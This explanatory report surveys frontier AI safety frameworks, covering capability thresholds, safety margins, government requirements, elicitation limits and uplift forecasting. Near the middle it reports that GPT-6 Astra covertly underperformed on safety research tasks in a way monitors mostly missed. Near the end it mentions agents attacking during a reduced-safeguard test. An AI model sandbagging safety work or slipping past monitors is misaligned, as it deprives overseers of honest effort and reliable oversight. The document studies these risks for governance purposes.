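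A model crosses the fourth threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. If effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would produce two years' growth in one, or a factor of 81. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

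OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is High for hacking if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

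Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release. Models rated Critical also need them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its February 2025 framework provides for early-warning tests with an alert level, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next tests. Under its first framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

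### How much room to leave

A model that passes one test may cross a threshold before the next, so a developer needs a safety margin. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold margin in scale between current models and a threshold. How long a margin lasts depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a margin of m lasts

ln m / ln g

years. A sixfold margin lasts about ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, but only about five months at the doubled rate. The formula also assumes that capability rises steadily with effective compute. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of trend, so a margin worth six months of ordinary progress would have been too small.

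Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large a margin should be. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

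By February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the threshold it then used for AI research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. It therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying on those assessments alone.

Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some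 circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In these reports, Anthropic must argue that the risks are justified, rather than show that a model passed a fixed set of tests. This lets Anthropic use new evidence, but leaves more to the judgement of the chief executive and one other senior officer, who approve the reports. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

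OpenAI uses a different kind of margin. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so in August 2026 with Astra, then unreleased. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a few days of tests showed such a large advance that the company could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

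OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. The caution was justified, and the AI Security Institute's December results supported the rating. But this kind of margin gives little advance warning. By the time OpenAI learned that Astra might need Critical safeguards, staff were already using the model.

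### What governments require

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must estimate in their safety plans when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. A company can meet this requirement even if its estimate turns out to be wrong.

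The *Frontier Governance Framework* is both OpenAI's public summary under the EU code and the safety framework that California law requires. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the older *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models under the EU rules.

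The United States has taken a less formal route. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argued in October that this amounted to a licensing system.

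### Why a score is only a lower limit

A test shows what a model did with particular prompts, tools and budget. Elicitation is the work testers do on this setup to bring out the model's full capability, and weak elicitation produces a low score. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

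Companies have made similar mistakes in their own safety tests. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had not used step-by-step reasoning or let the model make several attempts and keep the best. Allowing only one attempt can greatly understate what a model can do, because a model that usually fails may still succeed once in several attempts. Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

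OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to bring out a capability. It is therefore hard to show from a low score that a model is below a threshold, unless testers have good reason to think that more effort would not have raised the score much.

A model may also perform below its ability without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. OpenAI linked the drop to GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause, and its monitors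 mostly missed the behaviour.

The result shows that a model can score more than a third lower because of how someone describes the task. It does not show that Astra's hacking scores were too low, because it comes from research tasks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. The researchers could measure the gap because they had a matched set of tasks on which the model tried harder. A tester with only the lower score can't tell how much to add to correct for the gap.

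If testers suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming, the OpenAI framework requires them to find a way round this or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The second option is sensible but again depends on judgement, because a limit that is too high will trigger safeguards for almost every model, while one that is too low will still underestimate the model.

### Predicting harm from benchmark scores

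What matters for misuse is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this harmful capability uplift and measure it as

U = performance with the model / performance without it

where people without the model can still use ordinary tools such as search engines. If U is 1, the model does not help. If people cannot do the task at all without the model but can do it with the model, U is infinite.

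Measuring uplift requires experiments with people, which can take months. A government with 30 days before release could not always run one. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to obtain:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here B₁ to Bₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks, and the β values are weights that researchers would estimate from older models whose uplift they had already measured. They would then use the formula to predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and would run an experiment with people only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

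Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the formula to any data. It assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift in older models will hold for newer ones. Current studies are too few and too small to test this. None of the published studies they reviewed gives uplift ratios for more than three models on the same task. With three models and three benchmarks, researchers could almost always find weights that reproduce the results exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift.

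The measurements are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 2.1 in one Anthropic study of planning how to acquire biological weapons and 1.5 in another. Another study in the review had only eight people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They warn against treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of safety.

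Even with more data, a saturated benchmark can't measure further gains, although uplift can still rise. The formula also predicts gradual change, so it can't represent the jump to infinity when a model lets people do something they couldn't do before, which may be the change that matters most for a dangerous capability.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because a forecast based on a knowledge test would miss much of what determines whether a model helps someone to cause harm. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks, measuring each model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to make it help, and how usable its harmful answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the correlations between the three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. Jin and colleagues use their scores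 only to rank models, because their automated judge gave considerably higher marks than human experts did.

### How good the forecasts have been

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. They may have known about progress that outsiders could not see, though they also have commercial reasons for optimism.

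Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most people, but he predicted that the best model would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July.

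A company that uses a standard forecast to set its safety margin should allow for a large error, especially for progress that is faster than predicted. The evidence for this concerns revenue and mathematics rather than dangerous capabilities, and it comes from 18 months of unusually rapid progress, which may not be typical.

### Gradual growth and sudden steps

Thresholds work best when a capability grows gradually. A model then solves more of the easy tasks before it can do the hardest ones, which gives testers time to prepare. This is partly why Anthropic thought in 2024 that it could manage without a precise safety margin.

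In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance.

He is probably right about advance warning, since the jumps in hacking ability took experts by surprise. But a test can detect a sudden jump after it has happened, as OpenAI's tests did with Astra. The company then has little time to build safeguards, so it needs to start before it has evidence that a threshold is near. OpenAI partly plans for this in AI self-improvement. By the time its models reach the High level, it expects to have made significant progress on the security and safety research that the Critical level will require.

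### Models already in use

Testing before release can prevent customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't address harm that occurs while the company is developing it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered them. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that companies might also need to test models before using them internally, for example as coding assistants.

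Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Outsiders can therefore learn about models they might otherwise not hear of. But Anthropic is already using the model when the 30 days begin, so the analysis may come too late to prevent harm.

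OpenAI's framework already required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use of any model rated High for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face incident, the company has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run those models.

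OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, much as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. OpenAI said it would extend the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release.

Testing earlier is also risky. The Hugging Face attack began during a test with reduced safeguards, so a developer has to contain a model securely before finding out how dangerous it is. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, beginning with isolated environments for models still in research.
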